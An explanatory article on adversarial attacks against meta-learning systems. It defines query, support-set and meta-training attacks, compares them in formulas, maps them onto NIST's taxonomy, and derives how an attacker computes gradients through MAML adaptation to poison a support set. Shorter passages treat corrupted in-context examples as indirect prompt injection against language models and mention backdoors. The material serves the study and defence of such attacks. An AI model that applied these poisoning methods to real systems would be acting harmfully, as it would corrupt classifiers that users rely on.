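# Defining adversarial attacks on meta-learning: corrupted training tasks and corrupted support sets

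## Learning many tasks in order to learn a new one from a few examples

Meta-learning methods train a model on many small problems so that it can then learn a new one from a handful of labelled examples. An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of categories from thousands of pictures and can't name anything outside that list. A meta-learner learns roughly how to turn a few labelled pictures into a classifier, so it can handle categories that never appeared in its training. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) lists rare species, medical images and fraud with few known cases among the uses. The few new examples strongly affect what such a system learns, and an attacker can spoil the result by tampering with them or with the earlier training.

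### One task, in pictures

Suppose a biologist has five labelled photographs of each of five bird species and wants software that tells the species apart. This learning problem, together with its labelled data, is a task. The 25 photographs are the support set S, the only examples from which the model may adapt. Other photographs of the same species make up the query set Q, which tests how well the model has learned. A task with N classes and K support examples per class is called N-way K-shot, so this task is 5-way 5-shot, with NK = 25 support examples. Random guessing would get one query in five right on average.

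To prepare a model for the biologist, a developer collects photographs of many other species and builds practice tasks, called episodes, from them. For each episode, the developer picks five species at random, then five photographs of each as the support set and different photographs of the same species as queries. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced this way of training on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". The match need not be exact, since *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) got better results by training on 20 or 30 classes per episode before testing on five.

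The practice stage is called meta-training, and the later stage, when the biologist's photographs arrive, is called meta-test. During meta-training, the developer uses the query labels to find the model's errors and improve it. At meta-test, the labels are used only to score the result.

By convention, the classes used at meta-test do not occur in meta-training, but the two sets often come from the same dataset. For example, Snell's group trained on 64 of the 100 classes of colour photographs in miniImageNet, a common benchmark, and tested on 20 others. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found that, across eight datasets, pre-training on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by 33.41 percentage points over no pre-training, while pre-training on labelled data from a different domain raised it by 23.75. Published accuracies for few-shot learners therefore tend to overstate somewhat how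 well they learn unfamiliar classes, and this includes the baseline accuracies against which researchers measure an attack's damage.

### What meta-training minimises

Write θ for the meta-learner's parameters and D for the meta-training data, the whole stock of practice tasks. Adaptation is a function A that takes θ and a support set and returns φ:

φ = A(θ, S)

Here φ stands for everything the adapted model needs in order to answer a query, including any part of θ that adaptation left alone. The model's output for an input x is f(x; φ). A loss ℓ compares that output with the true label y and is small when the model gives y a high probability. Averaged over a query set, the loss is

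L(φ, Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ ℓ(f(x; φ), y), summing over the pairs (x, y) in Q.

Meta-training looks for the θ that makes this as small as possible after adaptation, on average over tasks:

θ = M(D), where M minimises the average of L(A(θ, S), Q) over the tasks (S, Q) in D.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) write the objective in nearly these terms in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*. The support set enters only through A, and the loss is computed on different examples, so fitting the support photographs lowers the loss only if it helps classify the others. Real training only approximates the minimum, and M is best read as the whole procedure that turns D into θ, including episode sampling, the optimiser and any preliminary stages.

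In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) use one formula of this form to express methods as different as standard training, gradient-based meta-learning and in-context learning. They also point out that any computation in A could equally well move into f, so the line between adapting and predicting is partly a matter of choice. They assign A all the work that does not depend on the query. This division is useful for studying attacks because a change to φ can affect every later query, whereas a change to x affects only one.

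### How one support example reaches φ

An attacker who alters a support photograph has influence only through A, so the details of A matter.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed the method known as MAML, in which θ is a starting point for a very short spell of ordinary training. Given S, the learner computes its loss on the support examples, finds the gradient (the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest) and takes a small step of size α the opposite way:

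φ = θ − α ∇ Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y), summing over the pairs (x, y) in S.

It may then repeat this a few times from the new point. Meta-training puts an outer loop around this short one. For each practice task, the developer computes φ from S, measures the loss of f(·; φ) on Q, and adjusts θ so that the same short training would have led to a lower loss. Because computing φ already involves a gradient, the outer adjustment needs the gradient of a gradient. Finn and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation because it drops the second-order part.

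Each support example is one term in that sum. The photograph and its label together produce a gradient vector, and adaptation adds −α times this vector to the parameters. Nothing in the formula limits the vector's length. With a single step, the contributions of the 25 photographs add up. From the second step on, they interact, because the learner computes each photograph's gradient at parameters that the other photographs have already influenced. Finn and colleagues describe their training as maximising the sensitivity of new tasks' losses to the parameters, so that small parameter changes bring large improvements. This sensitivity probably also lets a misleading gradient do more harm than it would in a less sensitive model.

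Prototypical networks, the method of Snell and colleagues, change no weights at all. A network g with parameters θ turns each image into a feature vector, and the learner averages the vectors of each class:

c = (1/K) Σ g(x; θ), summing over the K support images of one class.

The average c is the class's prototype, and φ consists of the N prototypes and θ. A query gets the highest probability for the class whose prototype is closest to its feature vector. With squared Euclidean distance, this is equivalent to a linear classifier with weights 2c and bias −c·c for each class, so averaging the feature vectors of a class's five photographs directly sets that class's weights.

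Here each support image has a fixed weight of 1/K in its class prototype. Suppose that feature vectors are single numbers, and that all five wren photographs sit at 0 and all five robins at 10, so the boundary between the species is at 5. If an attacker alters one wren photograph so that its feature moves to −20, the wren prototype shifts by a fifth of that, to −4. The boundary moves to 3, and a wren whose feature is 4 is now classified as a robin. With only one photograph per class, the altered photograph's feature would be the prototype. An attacker can also change an image's label, which determines the prototype it is averaged into. How far an attacker can move a feature vector depends on g, and a tiny change in pixels may move it a long way.

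MAML and prototypical networks, both from 2017, are now historical starting points. In their original papers, they reached 48.7% and 49.4% accuracy, respectively, on 5-way miniImageNet tasks with one photograph per class, where guessing gets 20%. They remain the clearest cases to reason about, and Xu and colleagues tested their attack on both.

Other networks take the support set as an input. The simplest version goes back to Vinyals and colleagues, whose model predicts a weighted mixture of the support labels, with more weight on the examples most similar to the query. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) introduced a more general model called SNAIL. It takes a sequence of the NK image-label pairs in random order, followed by the unlabelled query, and predicts the query's label. Some of its layers are convolutions that combine information from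 earlier positions in the sequence, and others use attention. An attention layer computes a key and a value for each earlier example, where the value is the content to pass on. It compares each key with the current position to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values.

In each attention layer of SNAIL, an example influences the prediction through how well its key matches the query and through what its value contains. Its weight is not fixed in advance: if one of 25 examples scores 5 against the query and the other 24 score 0, the softmax gives that example about 86% of the total weight. By contrast, in a prototypical network with five images per class, each image always has a weight of one fifth in its class's average.

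Requeima, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes*, took an intermediate approach with a model called CNAPs. A separate adaptation network reads S and, without any gradient steps, outputs a scale and a shift for each feature map of the image network, along with the final layer's weights for each class. The scales and shifts make up fewer than 0.7% of the model's parameters. A wren photograph in S affects the final weights for wrens. Every scale and shift also depends on a summary of the whole support set, so the same photograph changes how the network processes photographs of all five species. CNAPs also show why M has to mean the whole procedure, since the model is trained in two stages. The image network first learns by ordinary classification on a large dataset, and the adaptation network then learns from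 episodes while the image network stays fixed.

In-context learning takes the direct approach furthest. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, uses the term for the inner loop of meta-learning, which in GPT-3 happens within a single pass through the network and leaves the weights unchanged. The worked examples in a prompt correspond to S, the question at the end is the query, and φ is the model's internal state after processing the examples. The formulas fit pre-training slightly less well. θ = M(D) still holds, but D is mostly running text that isn't divided into tasks with support and query sets. Fifty, Duan and colleagues (2023) did train on explicit image tasks in *Context-Aware Meta-Learning*. Their transformer joins each support image's features to a vector for its label and processes all of them together with the query. On 8 of 11 benchmarks, it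 matched or beat a leading method that had been trained on those benchmarks.

Two details of these models affect the definitions. The order of the support photographs doesn't matter to the biologist, but a model that processes them strictly from first to last may give different answers for different orders. Fifty and colleagues designed their model so that order makes no difference. When a model mixes the support examples and the query in every layer, it is also hard to identify an adapted state that exists before the query arrives. Under the convention of Mittal and colleagues, φ is then just the support examples, which the model uses alongside its fixed weights.

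How much one example can affect an in-context model depends on the model's attention. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer that encodes each of k examples as a list of non-negative numbers that add up to one, then averages the lists with equal weights. Replacing one example can therefore change the entries of the average by at most 2/k in total, or 0.08 for 25 examples, although later layers may magnify the change. This limit doesn't hold for ordinary attention, which can weight examples unequally.

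In-context models are now the most widely used form of meta-learner. Wakayama and Suzuki describe in-context learning as central to working systems such as code assistants and tools that turn questions into database queries, and there are also in-context models for tabular data, such as Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026). The difference between changing weights and processing examples may be smaller than it looks. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that with squared loss, fixed features and a linear output layer, both approaches reduce to kernel ridge regression, a classical method that predicts from a new input's similarity to the training examples. Those conditions are restrictive, and the proof does not cover a full transformer.

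The original papers use these Greek letters differently. Snell and colleagues write φ for what is θ here. Requeima and colleagues write ψ for the adapted parameters and φ for the weights of the adaptation network, while Finn and colleagues write the adapted parameters as θ′.

### Evasion and poisoning

Research on attacks against ordinary classifiers distinguishes evasion from poisoning. In evasion, the attacker alters a test input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the trained model, which stays fixed, mislabels it. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies part of the training data so that the resulting classifier performs badly in general or fails on inputs the attacker chooses. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) explain in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* that few-shot learners are vulnerable to both.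 Unlike an ordinary classifier, however, a meta-learner has two sets of data that could be called "the training data", D and S.

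## Where an attacker can act, and what separates the two stages

An attacker who wants the biologist's bird classifier to fail need not go near the biologist's photographs. The developer's practice tasks settled θ long before those 25 photographs arrived, and the birds that the classifier has to name come later still. Along the way there are five places to interfere:

- Single examples inside the practice tasks. A corrupted support photograph spoils what the learner adapts to in that episode. A wrong query label enters the loss that meta-training minimises, so it rewards the learner for reaching a wrong answer.
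- Whole practice tasks. Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches*, allow an attacker to read all the data, choose a limited fraction of the tasks and replace every example in them with arbitrary points.
- Updates to the model. When several participants train a meta-learner jointly, each may send changes to the parameters instead of data, and a dishonest one can send harmful changes.
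- The support set at meta-test, here the biologist's 25 photographs.
- The query input at meta-test, here one photograph of a bird that the biologist wants to name.

### The five parts of a definition

A complete definition of an attack has five parts. The entry point is the data or update that the attacker corrupts. The permitted set B(·) contains every corrupted version the attacker may substitute, within a budget such as k altered photographs. The attacker's knowledge is what they can see of θ, S and the training procedure. The objective is the quantity the attacker tries to raise, such as the average loss on all queries or the loss on one species. The order of moves specifies who commits first among the attacker, the developer and the person who brings the queries.

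Most threat models include the first four in some form. Oldewage and colleagues describe their attacker by goal, capabilities and knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by learning stage, goal, capability and knowledge. Neither scheme has a separate heading for the order of moves, and leaving that order vague can change a result.

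The threat model in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) is a case in point. The attacker there knows the whole model and all the data, and may change the image or label of at most T support examples in any way that preserves the number of classes and shots. The aim is to change the prediction for a test sample and, over many test samples, to spoil as many predictions as possible. Suppose that T is 1 and there are two queries. One corrupted support set spoils only the prediction for query a, and another spoils only the prediction for query b. An attacker who sees each query before corrupting the support set spoils both predictions. An attacker who must corrupt the support set first, and then face both queries with it, spoils one. In general,

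average over queries of (max over S′ of the loss) ≥ max over S′ of (average over queries of the loss).

A success rate measured when the attacker already knows the query can therefore overstate the danger to a biologist who has not yet photographed the birds to be identified.

### Three attacks, three formulas

The table compares the main attacks using the notation introduced earlier. Each row gives the untargeted version, in which the attacker only wants the loss to be high.

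| Attack | The attacker chooses | The attacker maximises | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query attack | x′ in B(x) | ℓ(f(x′; A(θ, S)), y) | θ and S |
| Support-set attack | S′ in B(S) | the average of ℓ(f(x; A(θ, S′)), y) over queries (x, y) of the task | θ and the queries |
| Meta-training attack | D′ in B(D) | the average of L(A(θ′, S), Q) over new tasks (S, Q), where θ′ = M(D′) | S and Q of every new task |

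An attacker who cares about one class averages only over that class's queries, as Xu and colleagues do for their targeted attack. If the attacker corrupts model updates instead of data, θ′ is the result of the disturbed training run, and the rest of the formula does not change.

The formulas also differ in how much computation they require. To improve x′ with a gradient, the attacker differentiates f with φ fixed. To improve S′, the attacker must also differentiate A, which for MAML means backpropagating through every adaptation step. Computing the exact gradient for D′ would mean differentiating M, an entire training run, so attackers at that stage generally need approximations.

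### Two questions that separate the stages

The two stages differ in whose predictions an attack can affect. After a query attack, the prediction for another photograph x₂ on the same task is still f(x₂; A(θ, S)). After a support-set attack, it is f(x₂; A(θ, S′)), so the damage can affect every query on the task, but a different user with support set S₂ still gets A(θ, S₂). After a meta-training attack, that user gets A(θ′, S₂), even though S₂ is clean.

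An attack's type depends on whether it changed θ and whether it corrupted the victim's own support set. If it did neither, it can only be a query attack, which affects one prediction. If it corrupted only the support set, it is a support-set attack, which affects one task. If it changed only θ, it came through meta-training and can affect every later task. If it did both, the attacker used both stages.

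In the earlier example, wrens and robins have features at 0 and 10, with a boundary at 5. A query attack pushes one wren's feature past 5, so the classifier mislabels that one photograph. The support-set attack that moved the boundary to 3 makes the classifier mislabel every wren whose feature is between 3 and 5. A meta-training attack changes the network g that produces the features. If the new g gives all birds nearly the same number, the biologist's clean photographs no longer separate the species, and the next user may have the same problem with clean photographs of beetles.

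With MAML, it can be unclear whether an attack has changed θ, because adaptation itself changes weights. But adaptation changes only a copy, φ, made for one task, and leaves the stored starting point θ as it was. A practical test is whether the next user, with a clean support set, would start from the same parameters as before the attack.

Reach is about who an attack can harm, and is a poor guide to how badly. A meta-training attack may concentrate on one class that few users ever need. A support-set attack can harm many people if they share a task. For example, if a company puts the same worked examples into every customer's prompt, one attack on those examples harms all the customers.

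### Cases that straddle the line

Suppose the developer keeps the support sets that users upload and adds them to D for the next round of meta-training. A malicious user uploads a corrupted S′ for their own task, which at first affects nobody else. Retraining then changes θ, which affects users with clean support sets. The same 25 photographs were a support set when they were uploaded and meta-training data a month later. The two questions still work here if one asks them for each victim at each moment, rather than once for the corrupted file.

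This route has precedents outside few-shot learning. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016, large campaigns to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, and misleading ransomware samples submitted to the malware service VirusTotal. In each case, the attackers acted after the model's release and relied on later updates to it.

Some models keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled inputs after deployment, for instance by recomputing the statistics that normalise their internal signals. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) uses the term "test-time poisoning" for attacks that add malicious inputs to this stream, and cites earlier work in which corrupting a small fraction of a test batch was enough to hijack several such methods. Each input is both a query and a kind of unlabelled support example. If the model returns to θ after each batch, the damage ends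 with the batch, but if it carries its adjusted state forward, the damage can reach all later inputs to that deployed copy, while the developer's θ stays intact. The attack is then closest to a support-set attack on one very long task.

An attacker can also corrupt D first and S or x later. The standard example is a backdoor, where a hidden trigger planted in training takes effect when it appears in a later input. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. For a meta-learner and a corrupted support set, the joint attack is

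max over D′ in B(D) of the average over new tasks of [max over S′ in B(S) of L(A(M(D′), S′), Q)].

The attacker chooses D′ before knowing the victim's task and S′ afterwards, so the maximum over S′ sits inside the average. If the attacker is allowed to leave either D or S unchanged, the best joint attack does at least as much damage as the best attack at either stage alone. Large damage from a joint attack therefore doesn't show that both corruptions mattered. An experimenter also has to report the damage from D′ with clean support sets and from S′ with θ trained on clean D.

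### The query attack, and training against it

The query attack is an ordinary adversarial attack on a model that has already adapted. The attacker looks for an input x′ = x + δ in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any pixel that has moved more than ε to the nearest allowed value. The support set affects this attack only through φ. A new support set gives a new classifier, so the attacker has to compute a new perturbation or hope that the old one still works.

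*Adversarial Meta-Learning* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt to train against such inputs, using a variant of MAML called ADML. For each practice task, ADML makes perturbed copies of the support and query images and adapts twice from θ, once on the clean support images and once on the perturbed ones. It then tests the model adapted to perturbed images on clean queries and the model adapted to clean images on perturbed queries, and adjusts θ to lower both losses. On 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, with the larger of two perturbation sizes, ordinary MAML's accuracy fell from 48.47% to about 29% when either the support or the query images were adversarial. ADML's accuracy fell from 48.00% to between 40% and 43%.

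Adversarial images were already in a support set in 2018, two years before Xu and colleagues formally stated the support-set attack. But the one-step method that Yin's group used perturbs an image to raise the loss on that image, whereas a support-set attack is defined by choosing support images for the harm they do to later queries.

The perturbations were also small. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) attacked undefended learners on 5-shot miniImageNet with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full range. The accuracy of prototypical networks fell from 70.23% to 0.00%. R2-D2 and MetaOptNet, which refit only the last layer to each task, also fell to 0.00%, from 73.02% and 78.12%. MAML fell to 0.03%, and adversarial training during its adaptation to the new task raised that only to 1.55%. On Omniglot,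 a much easier dataset of handwritten characters, MAML kept an accuracy of 82.28% under attack.

Their remedy, adversarial querying, puts the query attack inside meta-training:

min over θ of the average over S and (x, y) of [max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; A(θ, S)), y)].

The developer first chooses θ, and the attacker then picks the worst perturbation δ for the adapted model. In each training episode, the learner adapts to clean support images, the developer perturbs the queries to raise the loss, and the outer update changes θ to lower it. With this training, R2-D2's accuracy under attack rose from 0.00% to 31.52%, while its clean accuracy fell from 73% to 58%.

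Goldblum and colleagues compare this with ADML, which reached 18.49% under the same attack when they re-implemented it. That large gap also reflects a difference in base learners. With MAML as the base for both, adversarial querying reached 23.07% under attack and 33.45% on clean images, while ADML reached 18.49% and 47.75%. Adversarial querying was therefore less than five points more accurate under attack and about 14 points less accurate on clean images, so whether it is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. It did better on both measures, with 25.15% and 40.06%, when MAML retrained only its last layer on each task.

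They also asked whether the developer should perturb the support images during training. On 5-shot miniImageNet, this slightly lowered MAML's accuracy under attack, to 22.55%. On 5-shot Omniglot, accuracy under attack fell from 95.85% to 77.73% unless the developer also trained adversarially while adapting to each new task. They argue that the loss on perturbed queries already measures what a user wants, which is correct answers under attack, and that perturbing support images doubles the number of attacks to compute. This is convincing for the query attack, but S is always clean in the formula, so it doesn't cover the case where someone has altered a biologist's 25 photographs.

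*Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) missed these early papers and reported none on the security of meta-learning. It also said that evasion probably did not apply, because companies used meta-learners internally to train new models. It instead described an attacker injecting "meta-data points", which are records of earlier tasks that the meta-learner learns from. The assumption of internal use no longer holds, because in-context models now accept examples from anyone who can write a prompt.

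### Why a test-time attack counts as poisoning

Researchers call a support-set attack poisoning, even though it happens at meta-test with θ fixed, as a query attack does. The standard definitions separate poisoning from evasion by when the attack occurs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places evasion mainly in the test phase and poisoning in the training phase, and NIST's taxonomy also defines poisoning as an attack during training.

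Attacks on an ordinary classifier can be sorted by when they happen or by the role of the corrupted data, with the same result, because the classifier learns from data before deployment and classifies data afterwards. For a support set, the two criteria give different results because the model learns from it after deployment. Oldewage and colleagues go by role. They call their attack poisoning because the model learns from the corrupted data, and they note that it happens after meta-training has ended. By the same criterion, their baseline, the swap attack, is a support-set attack, even though it makes perturbed images with an ordinary query attack before inserting them into the support set.

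Classifying the attack by role seems better because its practical consequences depend on role. The attack affects queries that the attacker never saw, so the biologist can guard the query photographs perfectly and still get wrong answers. Xu and colleagues add that poisoning a few images hardly changes a deep network that trains on a large dataset for many rounds, whereas a meta-learner adapts to a handful of images in a few steps. One photograph in 25 is 4% of the images from which the model learns the task. Classifying by time does make clear to the developer that cleaning D won't help. It also suits models such as SNAIL, where S′ is an adversarial input to a frozen network.

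### Attacks made with meta-learning, and other clashes of names

Some attacks have "meta" in their names because the attacker used meta-learning as a tool. *MetaPoison* (Huang and Geiping, 2020) makes small changes to training images so that a network trained on them misclassifies a chosen target image. Choosing the changes is a nested problem, because their effect shows only after the network has trained on the images, and *MetaPoison* approximates the solution by meta-learning. Its method is similar to that of MAML, which differentiates through learning to find a good starting point. The attacked models were ordinary image classifiers, including models on Google's Cloud AutoML service. They have no support set and no later tasks to adapt to, so the two questions that separate the stages do not apply.

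*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies the same idea to graphs, using gradients through the training process to decide what to alter. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) builds practice tasks out of the attacker's own data, so that the perturbations will also work on data the attacker does not hold. Its "support set" consists of the attacker's perturbed samples, which is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning. Other terms vary almost as much:

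| Source | Term in the source | Meaning in the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | "training set", "teaching data" | support set S |
| Xu and colleagues | "meta attack" | support-set attack |
| Oldewage and colleagues | "adversarial support poisoning", "support attack" | support-set attack |
| Yin and colleagues | a task's "training" and "testing" sets | support set and query set |
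| Goldblum and colleagues | "fine-tuning" | adaptation, A |
| Kong and colleagues | "training dataset" of a new task | support set S |
| Kong and colleagues | "support size" k | the number of candidate models that tasks come from; unrelated to support sets |
| *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* | the letter D | support set S, not the meta-training data |
| *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* | "support set" | the attacker's own perturbed samples |
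| *FedPoisonTTP* | "test-time poisoning" | corrupting unlabelled inputs that a deployed model adapts to |
| *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* | "meta-data points" | records of earlier tasks, closest to tasks in D |

### Where NIST's taxonomy puts each attack

For predictive models, most of the attacks are easy to match to categories. The query attack is evasion, which requires control of test data. Corrupting D is data poisoning, and corrupting the updates that participants send is model poisoning. An attack that lowers accuracy on all queries is an availability breakdown, and one that aims at chosen predictions is an integrity violation. Vassilev and colleagues classify MetaPoison as targeted poisoning with no special label, which is right because it attacks ordinary networks.

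The support-set attack fits the taxonomy less well. It comes after training, so it can't be poisoning by the taxonomy's definition. Yet the document lists FCert, which protects few-shot classifiers from poisoned support examples, among its certified defences against data poisoning. It also counts attacks on fine-tuning, where a pre-trained model learns from new data, as poisoning, and MAML's adaptation is a short fine-tuning run.

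For generative models, the NIST taxonomy divides attacks into training-time and inference-time attacks. An attacker who alters documents that a language model reads while it runs has what NIST calls resource control, and the resulting attack is an indirect prompt injection. If the model retrieves its worked examples from a database, those examples are its support set, and corrupting them is this kind of attack. The taxonomy therefore classifies attacks with the same support-set formula as poisoning for MAML and as inference-time attacks for language models, so a definition needs to include the entry point as well as the NIST category.

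## Stating an attack on the support set

In 2020, Xu and colleagues set out to define the parts of an adversarial attack that are specific to meta-learning. Their definition shows most of the choices involved in writing one. They published it in 2021 at SDM, a data-mining conference, but in late 2022 Oldewage and colleagues still described their own attack as, to the best of their knowledge, the first to poison trained few-shot classifiers. The two attacks are similar and differ mainly in which examples the attacker uses to compute the loss.

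### The victim and the goal

The victim is a trained meta-learner together with one new task. Xu and colleagues attacked MAML, prototypical networks and SNAIL. Their attacker computes gradients through the victim, so it must know θ, the adaptation rule A and the support set S.

In the non-targeted attack, the attacker wants the adapted model to do badly on the whole task, which for the biologist means wrong names across all five species. The objective is the support-set objective already given, the average of ℓ(f(x; A(θ, S′)), y) over any photograph the biologist might take later, not over a fixed list. In the targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to fail on one chosen class c, so the average covers only photographs whose true label is c.

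The word "targeted" has a second meaning in the wider literature. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) uses it for an attack that makes the model misclassify one particular test example. Making a model misclassify every wren and making it misclassify one photograph of a wren differ greatly in difficulty, so success rates for "targeted" attacks from two papers may not be comparable. The non-targeted goal causes less confusion because it matches what Zhao and colleagues call untargeted, indiscriminate or availability attacks.

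The targeted goal has no term for the other four species, so an attack that ruins classification of all five satisfies it just as well as one that ruins only the classification of wrens. An attacker who hopes the biologist won't notice needs a stricter goal, for example the average loss on wrens minus λ times the average loss on the other species, where λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden.

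### The budget

Xu and colleagues limit the attacker with two numbers, k and ε. The full problem is to maximise the average loss above over all S′ that meet three conditions:

- at most k of the NK support images differ from the originals
- in each altered image, no pixel value moves by more than ε
- every image keeps its label.

The number of altered images, k, might correspond to how many of the 25 photographs came from a contributor the biologist shouldn't have trusted. The pixel limit, ε, determines whether a person could see the change. At ε = 8/255, each pixel value can change by at most about 3% of its range, but the attacker can change all 21,168 values in an 84 × 84 colour image, each in whichever direction helps the attack.

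The labels stay correct, so a biologist who checks all 25 photographs by eye finds wrens labelled as wrens. Zhao and colleagues call this an input modification or clean-label attack. Other definitions use different budgets, such as allowing arbitrary changes to a few examples, and lead to different attacks.

### A loss the attacker can compute

The goal as written involves photographs that don't exist yet. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, restate the assumption that Xu's group made, which is that the attacker gets no feedback from the classification of queries. The attacker does hold the clean support set, whose images show the same five species with correct labels. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the unknown average with

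maximise over S′ in B(S): L(A(θ, S′), S).

The model adapts to the corrupted set S′, and the attacker scores it on the clean set S.

It matters that the second argument is S and not S′, because maximising the loss on S′ would steer an attacker away from some very effective attacks. Suppose again that wrens have features near 0 and robins near 10, and that the attacker moves all five wren photographs to 20. The wren prototype moves to 20 with them, so the loss on S′ is close to zero. Yet real wrens, near 0, are now closer to the robin prototype and are misclassified.

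Real learners show the same pattern. Tan and colleagues altered all five support images of a class, then used four of them as its support set and classified the fifth. On miniImageNet, a prototypical network classified the held-out image correctly 99.9% of the time, against 67.9% for clean images. A cross-attention network scored 100% against 78.3%, and a relation network 73.6% against 69.7%. A biologist who checked the support set by leaving out one photograph at a time would probably find the poisoned class unusually reliable. Tan's group based a detector on this self-similarity.

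Lu and colleagues similarly warn about a simplified formulation of ordinary poisoning in which the attacker and the learner share a single loss on the combined clean and poisoned training data. This loss need not reflect the effect on test data. The attack is more usually evaluated on a separate validation set. Xu's choice lies between the two, since S is clean but is also the data the attacker starts from.

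Using the stand-in means assuming that whatever makes the adapted model misclassify these 25 photographs also makes it misclassify others of the same species. This is reasonable because both sets of photographs show the same classes, but it can fail in at least three ways.

An attack can overfit to the examples used to optimise it. Oldewage and colleagues, whose attacker optimises on a separate set of queries, measured this for a learner called Simple CNAPs. On tasks from the ImageNet-based ILSVRC dataset, the attack cut accuracy from 52.2% to 1.5% on those queries, but only to 14.8% on new ones. There is no obvious reason why an attack optimised on 25 support images would overfit less.

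The stand-in loss is even less reliable when some support images are unaltered, because the model adapts to those images and the attacker then scores it on them. Suppose a prototypical network has one support photograph per species, a wren with feature value 0 and a robin with feature value 10, and the attacker moves only the robin photograph, to 2. The boundary moves from 5 to 1, so real wrens with features between 1 and 5 are now misclassified. But the clean wren photograph sits exactly on its own prototype, and the clean robin photograph, at 10, is still closer to 2 than to 0. Accuracy on S therefore stays at 100%, and with squared distances the average loss on S is still below 0.01, so the stand-in loss makes a harmful attack look almost ineffective.

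The support set may also be a poor sample of the task. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched 400 unaltered candidate images per class for the best and worst to use as support. With five images per class on miniImageNet, MAML's accuracy averaged 57.7%, but it was 10.2% with the worst images found and 79.6% with the best. If the biologist's wren photographs are unusual, a model that misclassifies them may still do well on ordinary wrens.

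All three failures weaken the attack, and none exaggerates the reported damage as long as the experimenter measures accuracy on queries the attacker never used. Low accuracy after such an attack is therefore good evidence of vulnerability, but high accuracy may only mean that the attacker relied on a poor stand-in.

### Following the gradient through adaptation

With the images to alter already chosen, the attacker improves them by projected gradient descent, as in a query attack, but with L(A(θ, S′), S) as the loss to raise. The pixels of an altered image x′ᵢ affect this loss only through φ, so the chain rule gives

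∂L/∂x′ᵢ = (∂L/∂φ) (∂φ/∂x′ᵢ).

Lu and colleagues write the same product for ordinary poisoning, but there the second factor is hard to compute because φ is the result of a whole training run. A meta-learner adapts in a few steps or none, so the attacker can compute this factor exactly.

For MAML with one adaptation step, φ is θ minus α times the sum of the support images' gradients. Differentiating with respect to one image leaves

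∂φ/∂x′ᵢ = −α ∂²ℓ(f(x′ᵢ; θ), yᵢ) / ∂θ ∂x′ᵢ,

a second derivative, taken once in the parameters and once in the pixels. Let v be the gradient of the clean loss at φ, meaning the direction in which φ would have to move to make the model worse on S. The attacker changes the pixels so that the image's own gradient points away from v. Adaptation subtracts that gradient, and so carries φ towards v.

For example, suppose a one-parameter model predicts θx with loss ½(θx − y)², and adaptation starts from θ = 0 with α = 0.5 and a single support example x = 1, y = 1. Adaptation gives φ = 0.5, and the loss on the clean example is 0.125. At φ = 0.5, v is −0.5 and ∂φ/∂x′ is 0.5. Their product is −0.25, so lowering x′ by 0.1 should add about 0.025 to the loss. With x′ = 0.9 and the same label, φ becomes 0.45 and the clean loss is 0.151, an increase of 0.026.

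Finn and colleagues note that standard software can compute the gradient through a gradient that MAML's training needs, which requires an additional backward pass. The attacker can use the same method to differentiate with respect to pixels instead of θ. Finn and colleagues could drop the second-order terms and still train, because θ also affects φ directly. The pixels affect φ only through the gradient in the adaptation step, so dropping all the second-order terms would give the attacker a gradient of zero.

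With several adaptation steps, the influence of a pixel accumulates. Starting from φ₀ = θ,

∂φₜ₊₁/∂x′ᵢ = (I − αHₜ) ∂φₜ/∂x′ᵢ − α ∂²ℓ(f(x′ᵢ; φₜ), yᵢ) / ∂φₜ ∂x′ᵢ,

where Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at φₜ. The last term is the image's new contribution at step t, and the first carries forward what it did earlier. Ten steps need ten rounds of this, and the attacker has to store or recompute the intermediate parameters.

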